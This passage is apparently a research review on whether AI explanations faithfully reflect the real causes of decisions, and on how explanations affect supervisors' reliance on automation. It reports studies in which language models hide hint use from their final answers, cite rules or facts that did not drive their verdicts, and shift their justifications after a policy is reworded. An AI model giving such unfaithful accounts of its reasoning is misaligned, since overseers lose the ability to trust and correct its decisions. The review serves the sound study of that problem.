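Some experiments give a model a hint and check whether its reasoning acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints such as an answer the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Young cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

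These rates depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement and where people look for it. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so an operator who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, came closer to testing norms. They gave seven open models the facts of legal cases and required them to name the rule behind each verdict. The researchers then replaced the rule and kept the facts. For example, a model might first decide whether reading a prisoner's medical letters violated the right to private life, and then whether it violated the ban on torture. The models named the correct rule in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. But changing the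 rule changed the verdict in only 30.0% to 76.7% of human rights and US Supreme Court cases, and in 43.3% to 50.0% of cases about confidentiality agreements.

A verdict that stays the same when the rule changes may be correct, since the act may violate neither rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also looked at the contract cases in which the two rules required different answers, so the verdict should always have changed. It changed in only 50.0% to 66.7% of them. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems, because there were only 12 such cases per model and the models often got contract questions wrong, so some may have consulted the rule and misapplied it. The rules did have some influence. In one set of human rights cases, changing the rule altered more verdicts than rewording the question did, for every model given both tests.

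Those models were small by current standards, but commercial models also leave influences out of their explanations. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models to match clients with financial advisors and name the three facts that mattered most. They then changed one fact at a time. In 57.6% of responses, changing a fact the model had not named altered the recommendation more often than changing the least influential of the three it had named. When the models rated the risk of prompts instead, this happened in 25.8% of responses.

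More reasoning helped with part of the problem. Pawar and colleagues also hid all the facts about a client except one, to see whether that fact alone would produce the same recommendation. By this measure, GPT-5.4 left out a more influential fact in 76% of its responses without reasoning and in 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

*RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models that apply written rules state all the required grounds for their decisions. On average, 40.2% of correct answers left out at least one required ground. In one example, a model rightly rejects a claim, which the policy does not cover. But the model gives a missed deadline as its reason, even though a valid waiver had excused the delay. The missed deadline is a bad justification but may be a faithful explanation, because it may really have been why the model rejected the claim.

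An explanation can also shift to fit a decision that changed for another reason. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that judged whether an agent had followed a safety policy. The model judged the agent's conduct safe all three times under the original wording, but when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning, it judged the same conduct unsafe and cited a copyright violation. An operator who saw only one of these explanations could not tell from it that the wording had changed the verdict.

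Such explanations still have value, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that they help people predict a model's behaviour. But an operator about to dismantle a valve needs to know whether this particular explanation is faithful, and an average across many answers cannot show that.

### Letting a checker decide

One remedy is to let a conventional program make the decision and use the language model only to put it into words. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, built a system of this kind for industrial sensors. When a reading looks wrong, detectors decide whether the process has changed, the instrument is faulty or something corrupted the data on the way. A language model then writes a short explanation, and a program checks several things, including that:

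- the cause is the one the detectors chose;
- every number appears in the evidence;
- the recommended next step fits that cause;
- no sentence asserts a different cause.

If the explanation fails a check or the model doesn't respond, the operator gets a standard message instead. In tests with four small models, 1,296 of 1,300 explanations passed. Klymenko rated 50 of these and found 46 faithful to the evidence. The checks cannot detect when the model uses a number incorrectly. Two explanations gave 40 seconds as the time a sensor had been stuck, when it was the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision.

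The detectors identified the cause correctly in 90% of 260 simulated incidents. When the models identified the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59%. But when the detectors were wrong, every explanation that passed the checks contained the same error.

This remedy also requires rules that a program can check. A limit of five misfills is easy to check, but a rule that stations must not be "unreasonably slow" would first need a more exact definition.

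### Removing the norm

Another remedy is to remove the norm that the explanation cites and run the decision again on the same facts. If the decision changes, the norm made a difference. Changing a cited fact tests it in the same way. In the heater example, engineers could enter a recent inspection date, and the agent would still stop the station, which would show that the inspection was not the reason.

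Suppose the plant agent says that it stopped the station because of the withdrawal rule, which takes effect after five misfills in a row. The repair rule takes effect at the same point. Suppose also that a station waiting for a repair gets no bottles. The engineers replay the morning's data on a copy of the program:

| Change | Can the station get another bottle? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Remove the withdrawal rule | No, because it is waiting for a repair |
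| Remove the repair rule | No, because it is off the plant agent's list |
| Remove both rules | Yes |
| Remove an unrelated rule about flushing | No |
| Keep all the rules but change the fifth reading from 183 to 200 ml | Yes |

Either rule is enough to stop the station, so removing only the withdrawal rule leaves the decision unchanged, and an engineer who tried this might wrongly conclude that the explanation was false. Removing both rules changes the decision. Changing the reading does too, because both rules depend on the count, which a good fifth bottle would reset. The operator therefore has a reason to check the sensor first, although the replay cannot show whether the reading was right.

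Testing the removal of every combination of rules quickly becomes impractical, since ten rules already have 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations. Engineers can reduce the number by starting with the rules whose conditions were true when the agent made the decision.

People run into the same problem when they act on an explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family who are refused public housing because they have too much money and also own a suitable home. A language model mentions only the money. The explanation is true, but if the family spends the money and applies again, they will still be refused because they own the home.

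Arunkumar V shows that acting on one reason can reverse a decision only if that reason shares a fact with every other reason. The plant's two rules share the count of misfills, but the family's two reasons share no facts. In six of the seven rule systems in the study, acting on a single reason was almost never enough to reverse the decision when several applied. Five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, cited enough facts to make a different decision possible in 92% to 99% of these cases. With four or more separate reasons, the models' average fell to 84%. Asking for every rule that led to the decision helped weaker models considerably.

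A language model's answers can vary, so a removal test needs repeated runs. Pawar and colleagues calculate a necessity score:

- Necessity = number of runs in which the decision changes ÷ number of valid runs

Suppose a language model replaces the plant agent and, with all the rules in place, always stops the station. When the engineers remove both the withdrawal and repair rules, the model keeps the station running in 12 of 20 runs, a necessity score of 0.6. When they remove an unrelated rule of similar length, it keeps the station running in 3 of 20 runs, a score of 0.15. Removing the cited rules therefore changes the decision more often than removing an unrelated one. But the model still stopped the station in 8 of the 20 runs without the cited rules, possibly because it had learned in training to stop failing machines.

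*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) shows why the unrelated edit is needed. Models chose between several options and said what information was missing from one they had rejected. Rastogi then added that information and asked again. In one of the three main experiments, this changed the models' choices significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same option. The other two did not confirm the result. The clearest effect came from the irrelevant sentence, which attracted more choices when Rastogi added it to the option the model had criticised than when he added it to one the model had not mentioned. Without the unrelated edit as a control, an engineer could mistake such an effect for the influence of a norm.

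### Requiring a source

Engineers can also require explanations to cite each rule, for example by number, wording and version. The operator can then spot an invented rule, or notice that the minimum of 190 ml is out of date. But even a genuine rule may have had no influence on the decision.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) measured this limitation in a system that screens for money laundering. The researchers removed important evidence that the model had cited and checked whether it revised its explanation. The system scored 0.57 for faithfulness when it only had to retrieve evidence, and 0.76 with added checks on what would change the decision. Citing sources therefore produces more faithful explanations when combined with something like a removal test.

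### Whether optimising systems can respond to norms

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that some AI systems can never respond to norms, however well they seem to follow them. The argument concerns systems that work entirely by optimisation, a category in which Sarma includes language models trained on human feedback. It runs as follows:

1. Norms are more than rules. Programmers can list rules, but a norm such as "do not assert things without enough evidence" also applies to situations that nobody foresaw. No finite list of rules can replace it.
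2. A system that responds to norms must treat some limits as absolute. It must not cross them in exchange for enough of something else.
3. It must also have an alarm that stops it at such a limit. The alarm cannot depend on the reasoning it monitors, or it would need another monitor, and so on without end. Sarma compares it to the pain that makes someone pull their hand off a hot stove without thinking.
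4. Training on human feedback combines all values into a single score. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction.
5. The trained system always continues towards a high-scoring output. It may refuse a request because refusing scores well, but it never stops because going on would be wrong.
6. These systems therefore meet neither requirement, and making them larger or training them better will not help.

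The fourth and fifth steps are open to doubt because, even if training rewards a single score, the finished model may not calculate or maximise that score when it runs. Sarma accepts a similar point about people, that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced minds that work by their own logic. Sarma replies that anything a model learns through this kind of training remains a weighted part of its reward, but whether that is true of the finished model is the point in dispute.

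An optimiser also doesn't have to combine its values into one score. The shopping robot will not steal for any number of extra goods, because the rule against theft has a higher priority. Sarma objects that a ranked system must at some point stop pursuing the higher value and turn to the lower one, and that this point reveals a trade-off. But the shopping robot uses its lower priority only to choose between plans that are equally good on the higher one, so it never gives up any of the higher value. It still lacks the separate alarm, which Sarma also requires.

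A supervisor may need only an agent that reliably conforms to its rules, and a way for people to check that it does, rather than an agent that responds to norms in Sarma's sense. The norms in the bottling plant are what Sarma calls rules, and Sarma accepts that engineers can configure AI systems to follow rules. An interlock keeps the valve shut without understanding why spills are bad. Sarma dismisses filters and other outside constraints as "external management", but engineers can test a filter without understanding the model behind it, which is an advantage for an operator. By contrast, Sarma concedes that no outside observation can prove that a system has the required alarm.

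Reliable conformity is still hard to achieve, and the experiments give little reason to think a language model achieves it just because it can name the right rule. Conformity is also not enough when the rule is wrong, for example when nobody has updated the plant's definition of a misfill. Somebody has to notice that the rule no longer serves its purpose. Sarma leaves this kind of judgment to people, and warns that they will stop using it if they have to approve decisions too quickly.

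## Testing explanations with supervisors

An operator can receive a faithful explanation of why the plant agent stopped the filling station and still dismantle a working valve. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without them. In their study of the shopping robot, which cited norms, Kasenberg and colleagues asked people only what they thought of its answers. Better evidence about decisions comes from experiments on ships, uncrewed vehicles and factory inspection, but the explanations in those experiments rarely named a norm.

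### What to measure

An explanation can affect a supervisor in several ways, and each needs its own measure:

| Measure | How to test it on the bottling line | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask how many misfills in a row stop a station | Someone can know the rule without noticing that it is out of date |
| Prediction of the agent's next act | Describe a station with three misfills in a row and ask what the agent will do | Someone can predict a decision without noticing that it is wrong |
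| Situation awareness | Pause a simulation without warning, hide the screens and ask what is happening, why, and what comes next | The pause interrupts the work and may put the operator on alert |
| Workload | Ask how demanding the task was | Extra effort may be worthwhile if decisions improve |
| Trust | Ask for agreement with statements such as "I trust the plant agent" | The agent may not deserve the trust |
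| Appropriate reliance | Count the right decisions the operator accepts and the wrong ones the operator overrules | Someone has to establish which decisions were right |
| Time to a correct intervention | Time the operator from the first sign of a fault to the right action | The average leaves out operators who never act |

Questions that test comprehension and prediction have right answers, so they can show when someone is confident but has misunderstood. Asking people whether they understand is easier, and many studies do only that.

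The NASA Task Load Index is a common measure of workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used it in an experiment on uncrewed vehicles. People rate six sources of load, such as mental demand and frustration, from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of sources, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. To calculate the score, researchers multiply each rating by the number of times the person chose that source, add the results, and divide by 15. If someone rates mental demand at 80 and chooses it in all five of its pairs, it contributes 80 × 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 27 points to the score.

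How much people say they trust a system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) asked 72 students how much they trusted an aid for steering a ship and recorded how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for only about 20% (0.45²) of the variation in how often students followed the advice. An explanation that raises trust may therefore change few decisions.

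The average time to a correct intervention can mislead because it leaves out operators who never intervene. If nine operators each shut off a leaking station after 20 seconds and a tenth never notices the leak, the average is still 20 seconds. A study should also report how many operators failed to intervene.

### Accepting right and wrong decisions together

Suppose the plant agent requests 100 repairs over several months. In 80 cases the valve really is blocked. In the other 20, the level sensor or the flow estimate is at fault and the repair would be pointless. These invented figures show what the operator might do with and without an explanation:

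| Operator's response | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a needed repair | 64 | 76 |
| Refuses a needed repair | 16 | 4 |
| Approves a pointless repair | 8 | 14 |
| Refuses a pointless repair | 12 | 6 |
| Correct responses in total | 76 | 82 |

With the explanation, the operator makes six more correct decisions but also approves 14 pointless repairs instead of 8. The explanation has made the operator more willing to approve any request, and this raises the number of correct decisions because most of the agent's requests are right.

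Signal detection theory, a method for analysing decisions under uncertainty, separates the ability to tell right from wrong decisions from the general readiness to accept them. Let H be the hit rate, the proportion of right decisions that the operator accepts, and F the proportion of wrong decisions that the operator accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.8) ≈ 0.84. Then:

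- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and a negative c means the operator leans towards accepting. Without the explanation, H is 64 ÷ 80 = 0.80 and F is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40, which gives d′ = 1.09 and c = −0.29. With the explanation, H is 0.95 and F is 0.70, which gives d′ = 1.12 and c = −1.08. The operator's ability to spot a pointless repair has hardly changed, but the bias towards approval has grown sharply.

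Whether this is harmful depends on how often the agent is wrong. If half its requests were pointless and the operator responded at the same rates, the explanation would lower the share of correct decisions from 70% to 62.5%. The loss from each kind of error also matters. The explanation prevents 12 wrongful refusals and causes 6 pointless repairs, so it helps only if a pointless repair loses the plant less than twice as much as a wrongful refusal. If a pointless repair takes an hour and a wrongful refusal wastes ten minutes' worth of bottles, the plant loses 640 minutes without the explanation and 880 with it.

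A study of appropriate reliance therefore needs to report both the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, which is the proportion of wrong decisions that people overrule. Here the correct rejection rate falls from 60% to 30%. Researchers call accepting a wrong decision misuse and rejecting a right one disuse.

### Rating the shopping robot

In *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg and colleagues tested their shopping robot's answers with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They recruited 90 and analysed the ratings of 89, after a technical fault lost one person's data. Each participant read five transcripts of a person questioning the robot, all in one of three versions:

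- Full system: the robot named the rules in ordinary English.
- General replies: the robot referred to rules without naming them, as in "The alternative would have broken more important rules." Kasenberg and colleagues wrote these replies by hand.
- Literal formulas: the robot gave the same content as the full system but barely translated the logic. Its ban on theft began "always not leave the store and holding thing".

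After each transcript, participants rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The statement for intelligibility was "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate." The one for the mental model was "I understand how the robot makes decisions," and the one for trust was "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way."

| Rating | Effect of the version | Full system against literal formulas | Full system against general replies |
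|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligibility | F(2, 86) = 14.26, p < .001, η²ₚ = .25 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Mental model | F(2, 86) = 16.82, p < .001, η²ₚ = .28 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | F(2, 86) = 5.70, p = .005, η²ₚ = .12 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

F compares the differences between the groups with the variation within them. The p-value is the probability of differences at least this large if the version had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. η²ₚ is the share of the variation in ratings that the version accounts for. The version explained about a quarter of the variation in intelligibility but only an eighth of the variation in trust. The two simpler versions did not differ significantly from each other on any rating.

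The comparison with general replies is the closest test of whether naming a norm increases trust, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless write that the study confirmed their hypothesis about trust in comparisons with both simpler versions. With about 30 people in each group, the result is consistent with either a modest effect or no effect. Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the full system also answered follow-up questions about what the robot would have done instead, and participants may have liked that extra detail rather than the norms.

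The mental model ratings measure how well people thought they understood the robot. To test their actual understanding, the researchers could have asked what the robot would do with enough money for both items. Someone who understood its rules would answer that it would buy both.

Participants in this study read about a robot that had finished its shopping and had followed its priorities correctly, so, unlike supervisors, they had no decision to approve or mistake to catch. The study shows that people find a norm easier to understand in plain English than in a half-translated formula. It cannot show whether an operator who reads the norm makes better decisions.

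### Supervising ships under the navigation rules

Ships are the closest parallel to the bottling plant, because a ship's collision avoidance system must follow written norms while a navigator supervises it. The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea specify, for example, which of two ships must give way when their courses cross. A navigator may still have good reasons to depart from the system's plan.

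van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, gave 34 navigators the task of interpreting what such a system was doing in 16 traffic situations. Half the experiment's design concerned the traffic, which was either simple or complex. The rest concerned the display, which had four levels of transparency and could include the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. It also kept their understanding of the system's reasoning from deteriorating in complex traffic. But they took longer to comprehend the system's plans when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise care in using such displays when time is short.

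The displays had a solid basis in practice. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators about collision avoidance under the regulations, and five navigators helped design the interface. However, situation awareness is only a step towards a good intervention, because a navigator who understands exactly why the system is turning to starboard may not notice that the turn is wrong.

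Better displays do not always improve situation awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reviewed 17 earlier studies. Some experiments found overall gains, while others had mixed results that depended on the display and the measure. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025) tested nautical students and licensed navigators in a simulator, pausing the task to ask them questions. Participants preferred displays that helped them foresee what would happen, but the displays did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions. This passivity is a serious side effect for supervisors because their job is largely to step in.

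#### Citing a rule by number

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, built a display that can name the navigation rule behind a manoeuvre. Their collision avoidance system gives every possible manoeuvre a cost, which is the sum of seven parts, including the risk of collision, non-compliance with the navigation rules and deviation from the planned course. It proposes the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain this choice over an alternative, the program:

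1. finds the parts of the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre does better than the alternative;
2. selects the part with the largest difference;
3. puts it into a standard sentence, which cites a rule number if that part is compliance with the rules.

Suppose the proposed manoeuvre has penalties of 2 for risk, 1 for rule-breaking and 5 for deviation, a total of 8, while the alternative has penalties of 4, 6 and 1, a total of 11. The proposal's largest advantage is 6 − 1 = 5 for compliance, so the explanation would cite the rule. It would not mention that the alternative keeps closer to the planned course, because the method uses only the points in the proposal's favour. Such an explanation can be entirely true and still push the supervisor towards approval.

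Four experienced officers each watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or take over. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but were less certain that the information was enough to make a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations increased workload. One officer largely ignored the explanation in a simple encounter because the planned path on the map was clear enough, while another thought explanations could speed up decisions when several ships were involved.

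The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two oncoming ships, where the officers wanted to contact the other vessels and choose a manoeuvre that broke a navigation rule. An experienced supervisor may know a good reason to depart from a norm that the system follows correctly. But Jose and colleagues had not established which proposals were right, so the refusals don't show whether the officers relied on the system appropriately.

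Jose and colleagues conclude that contrastive explanations support supervision effectively. Ratings from four people, without a comparison group, are too little evidence for that, and the paper warns that the novelty of the display may have improved the ratings. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, which is impossible when a real ship is approaching.

#### Knowing that the system considers the rules

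The ship-steering experiment by Pharmer and colleagues had many more participants, though they were psychology students. Each had to avoid a collision in 40 simulated encounters using an aid called Caskade, which recommended turning left, turning right or going straight. The students had learned that a ship giving way should pass behind the other one, which usually means turning right. Caskade sometimes recommended a left turn because it was safer or more efficient. In the first experiment, its advice was wrong in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn.

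An earlier version of Caskade ignored the navigation rules. The new version took them into account, and the researchers told the students so beforehand. They report that students followed its correct left-turn advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% for the earlier version. Knowing that Caskade took the rule into account may have made people more willing to accept advice that went against it. Students also followed wrong advice less often, 68% of the time compared with 85%.

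The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. They come from two separate studies with different participants, and Caskade's method of choosing a turn changed along with the instructions. Pharmer and colleagues also say elsewhere in their paper that students followed the earlier version's left-turn advice 63% of the time, which would mean there was no increase. The figures for wrong advice are based on only four encounters per person.

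In a second experiment, with 56 students, half also saw a confidence rating for each of Caskade's recommendations. The rating made no significant difference. Students who saw it followed 76.2% of correct turn advice, compared with 74.5% for the others, and 60.6% of wrong advice, compared with 51.3%.

### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Military research provides the clearest data on how explanations affect reliance. In two experiments, one by Mercado and colleagues and a later one in Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues' *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), people managed several uncrewed vehicles with an agent's advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) that people in both experiments used the advice more accurately when they saw more of the agent's reasoning.

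Tatasciore and colleagues tried to replicate this with 131 students and a program called the Recommender. On each of 200 missions, the students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The better choice depended on how quickly each would arrive, how easily others would discover it and how much fuel it would use. The weights of these factors differed between missions, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores. The Recommender recommended the wrong vehicle on a quarter of the missions because it had overlooked such a condition or miscalculated its effect.

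With low transparency, students saw the recommendation and how much weight each factor had. With high transparency, they also saw which conditions the Recommender had considered and how it had calculated each score. Every student worked with both displays. These are the results for the 64 students who saw no additional information about the Recommender's confidence:

| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
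|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c; negative means leaning towards acceptance) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust (1–5) | 2.29 | 2.58 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for wrong recommendations. In a block of 100 missions, 75 recommendations were right and 25 were wrong. High transparency raised the number of right recommendations that students accepted from about 64 to 68, but they accepted about 7 wrong ones with either display. This result is better than the one in the invented example, where acceptance of wrong decisions also rose. But the explanation did not help the students catch errors, and catching errors is the main reason to have a supervisor.

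The high-transparency display contained the evidence for every error that students missed. If the Recommender had overlooked rain, for example, the rain symbol was on the map but missing from the graph of its calculations, so a student who compared the two would have found the mistake. Students still missed more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations, so an explanation that contains the evidence of an error isn't enough unless the supervisor also compares it with other information.

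The other 67 students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. This had no overall effect on accuracy, but it influenced individual decisions. The students overruled 74% of wrong recommendations when the Recommender was somewhat confident and only 64% when it was highly confident.

#### When the adviser is usually right

In an experiment with 193 participants, Gegoff and colleagues made the Recommender right 65% of the time for some and 90% of the time for others. Participants also had to judge whether the information behind each recommendation was accurate. In some missions, the Recommender chose the right vehicle despite an error in its calculations, so the correct response was to accept the recommendation but mark the information as wrong. Asking for both judgments distinguishes people who understand why a decision is right from those who merely agree with it.

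The more detailed display raised the proportion of fully correct acceptances from 88% to 94%. It was especially useful with the less reliable Recommender, because it kept people from rejecting good advice from a source that was often wrong. It also reduced the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds, but did not significantly change trust or how often people overruled wrong advice.

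Among participants with the more detailed display, those whose Recommender was usually right overruled 65% of its errors, compared with 76% for those whose Recommender was less reliable. The evidence for this difference is not strong, since a test of whether it depended on the display was not significant, but it fits the common finding that people check a reliable adviser less. Explanations may therefore give the least protection in a plant where the agents rarely make mistakes, because an operator who has approved many sound repairs may see little reason to read the next explanation.

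#### Letting people ask for more

Designers could show operators the details only on request, in the hope that people will read more carefully what they have asked for. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students and a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. Students asked for the detailed display on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. Twelve students in the first and 21 in the second never asked for it.

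Being able to choose between the displays did not make participants' decisions more accurate than always having either one. In the first experiment, students asked for details more often when they found a mission difficult, but not significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% against 37%). This is a problem for an operator's display that hides details behind a click, because operators may not open them when a stop looks routine but leads to a costly repair.

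Neither experiment found a significant overall difference in sensitivity between the two fixed displays, which conflicts with the 2024 result. When the researchers combined six of their own experiments, including these two, the detailed display did improve sensitivity, and people accepted right recommendations more often. They were also faster and more inclined to agree, but the display did not significantly increase how often they overruled wrong recommendations. The analysis covered only one research group's work on one task, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

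In another study from the same group, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the recommendation from the information behind it. The information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The researchers had expected the information to be most useful to people who had no recommendation and had to work out the answer alone.

### Inspecting products in a factory

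In one factory experiment, an explanation helped people catch errors. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, recruited all the available workers on one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each had 35 minutes to inspect images of 200 products and decide whether they were defective. All saw an image of a faultless product for comparison and an AI system's quality score from 0 to 100. Workers in one condition received no explanation, while those in the other also saw a heatmap that highlighted where the system had detected a possible defect.

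The researchers then repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists in the United States, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for normal and abnormal images:

| Measure | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
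| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Factory workers who saw heatmaps were better both at accepting the AI system's correct outputs and at rejecting its wrong ones, and 73.1% of them did better than the AI system alone. The heatmaps did not slow them down. Workers took an average of 4.88 seconds per image with heatmaps and 5.01 seconds without.

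The radiologists' results resemble the invented example. Those with heatmaps followed more of the system's right predictions, but also more of its wrong ones, and their overall accuracy rose because the right predictions were more common. Radiologists with and without heatmaps detected the same proportion of lesions, 90.4%. Balanced accuracy improved in both professions, but that measure alone does not show that the radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the system's errors.

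Senoner and colleagues did not test why the results differed, but the reason may be the task. A factory worker can compare the highlighted spot with the image of a faultless product and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist still has to decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, and the highlighting may make it seem more like one. If so, an explanation helps people catch errors when they can check it quickly against independent evidence. For the operator at the bottling plant, this would mean measuring the last bottle by hand.

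A heatmap explains a prediction but contains no norm. It directs the worker to a component without defining what counts as a defect or explaining why a product with that defect must not leave the factory. This may be enough when everyone knows the standard, but it would not help anyone discover that the standard had changed.

Results for the automation of a single component may also not carry over to an agent that runs a whole process. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on the automation of industrial plants. Transparency improved people's performance in the two experiments where automation controlled individual components, but not in the third, where an agent with its own displays took over entire procedures. The plant agent, which reassigns orders and requests repairs, is more like the agent in the third experiment than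 the automation in the other two.

### Which experiments explained a rule

The experiments differ in what they explained and in whether anyone could rely on the explanation wrongly:

| Experiment | What people learned | Type of explanation | Decision they made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Which rules the robot followed and which an alternative would have broken | Rule | None |
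| Jose and colleagues | The proposal's greatest advantage, sometimes with a rule number | Rule or other part of a calculation | Accept or take over, with no established right answer |
| Pharmer and colleagues, first experiment | That the aid considered the navigation rules | Rule, but only in general and before the task | Which way to turn, with some wrong advice |
| Tatasciore and colleagues; Gegoff and colleagues | How the program had scored two vehicles | Calculation | Which vehicle to send, with some wrong advice |
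| Senoner and colleagues | Where the system had detected a possible defect or lesion | Prediction | Whether to follow the system, with some wrong predictions |

None of these studies gave trained supervisors the norm behind each decision while some of the decisions were wrong. The norm itself was never at fault either. In the vehicle experiments, for example, the weights were always correct and only the Recommender's calculations went wrong, but an operator may have to deal with a program that has correctly applied an outdated rule.

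### A test with planted faults

A suitable test would put trained operators in charge of a simulated bottling line and plant faults in both the facts and the norms. Each operator would handle 40 stops, with two minutes for each, while also clearing occasional jams elsewhere on the line. They could measure a bottle by hand, open the customer's order or look up the plant's rules, but each check would take time. The stops would be of five kinds:

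| Number | What the display reports | What a check would reveal | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Five misfills, the last at 183 ml | The bottle holds 183 ml and the valve is blocked | Approve the repair |
| 4 | Five misfills, the last at 183 ml | The bottle holds 187 ml, which is still too little, and the valve is blocked | Approve the repair and report the reading |
| 4 | Five misfills, the last at 183 ml | The bottle holds 200 ml | Refuse the repair and have the sensor checked |
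| 4 | Five misfills, all between 183 and 189 ml | The customer now accepts bottles from 180 ml upwards | Restart the station and report the outdated definition |
| 4 | Three misfills and a request for repair | The rules prescribe cleaning after three misfills | Have the valve cleaned and report the bug |

The case of the bottle with 187 ml is based on Gegoff and colleagues' idea of a correct decision with an error in the reasoning behind it. An operator who notices the error but refuses the repair is treating any mistake in an explanation as proof that the decision is wrong.

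The researchers would divide the operators into four groups. The first would see only that the station had stopped and needed a repair. The second would also see the facts, namely the volumes, the times and the result of the cleaning. The third would see these facts and the norm, including its limits and the date of its last revision. The fourth would see the facts and an irrelevant service history as long as the norm. Without the fourth group, any benefit of the norm could be due to the operators having more to read.

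Seeing the norm could help operators catch some faults but make them miss others. An operator who sees "minimum 190 ml, last revised in March" has a reason to compare it with a newer order, and one who sees a limit of five can tell that three misfills should not have triggered a repair. But a sound and familiar rule could distract the operator from a false sensor reading. The researchers should report a separate correct rejection rate for each kind of fault, since an average could hide a gain for one kind and a loss for another.

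Approving or refusing a recommendation is only part of a supervisor's job. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a study of electricity grids, describes a more realistic procedure. Each participant worked at two consoles, one representing the live grid and the other a "study mode". They had to identify the problem, decide what to do and carry it out in the simulation. Researchers could test bottling operators the same way, measuring how long each one takes to perform the right action and counting anyone who never does as a failure.

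The researchers should also record which checks operators make and, as Mansi and colleagues suggest, compare them with the checks the designers intended. Here, the date of the last revision should lead operators to open the customer's order. If operators who see the norm refuse more of the outdated stops without opening the order, the display may only have made them more suspicious in general. In that case, they would probably refuse more of the needed repairs too.

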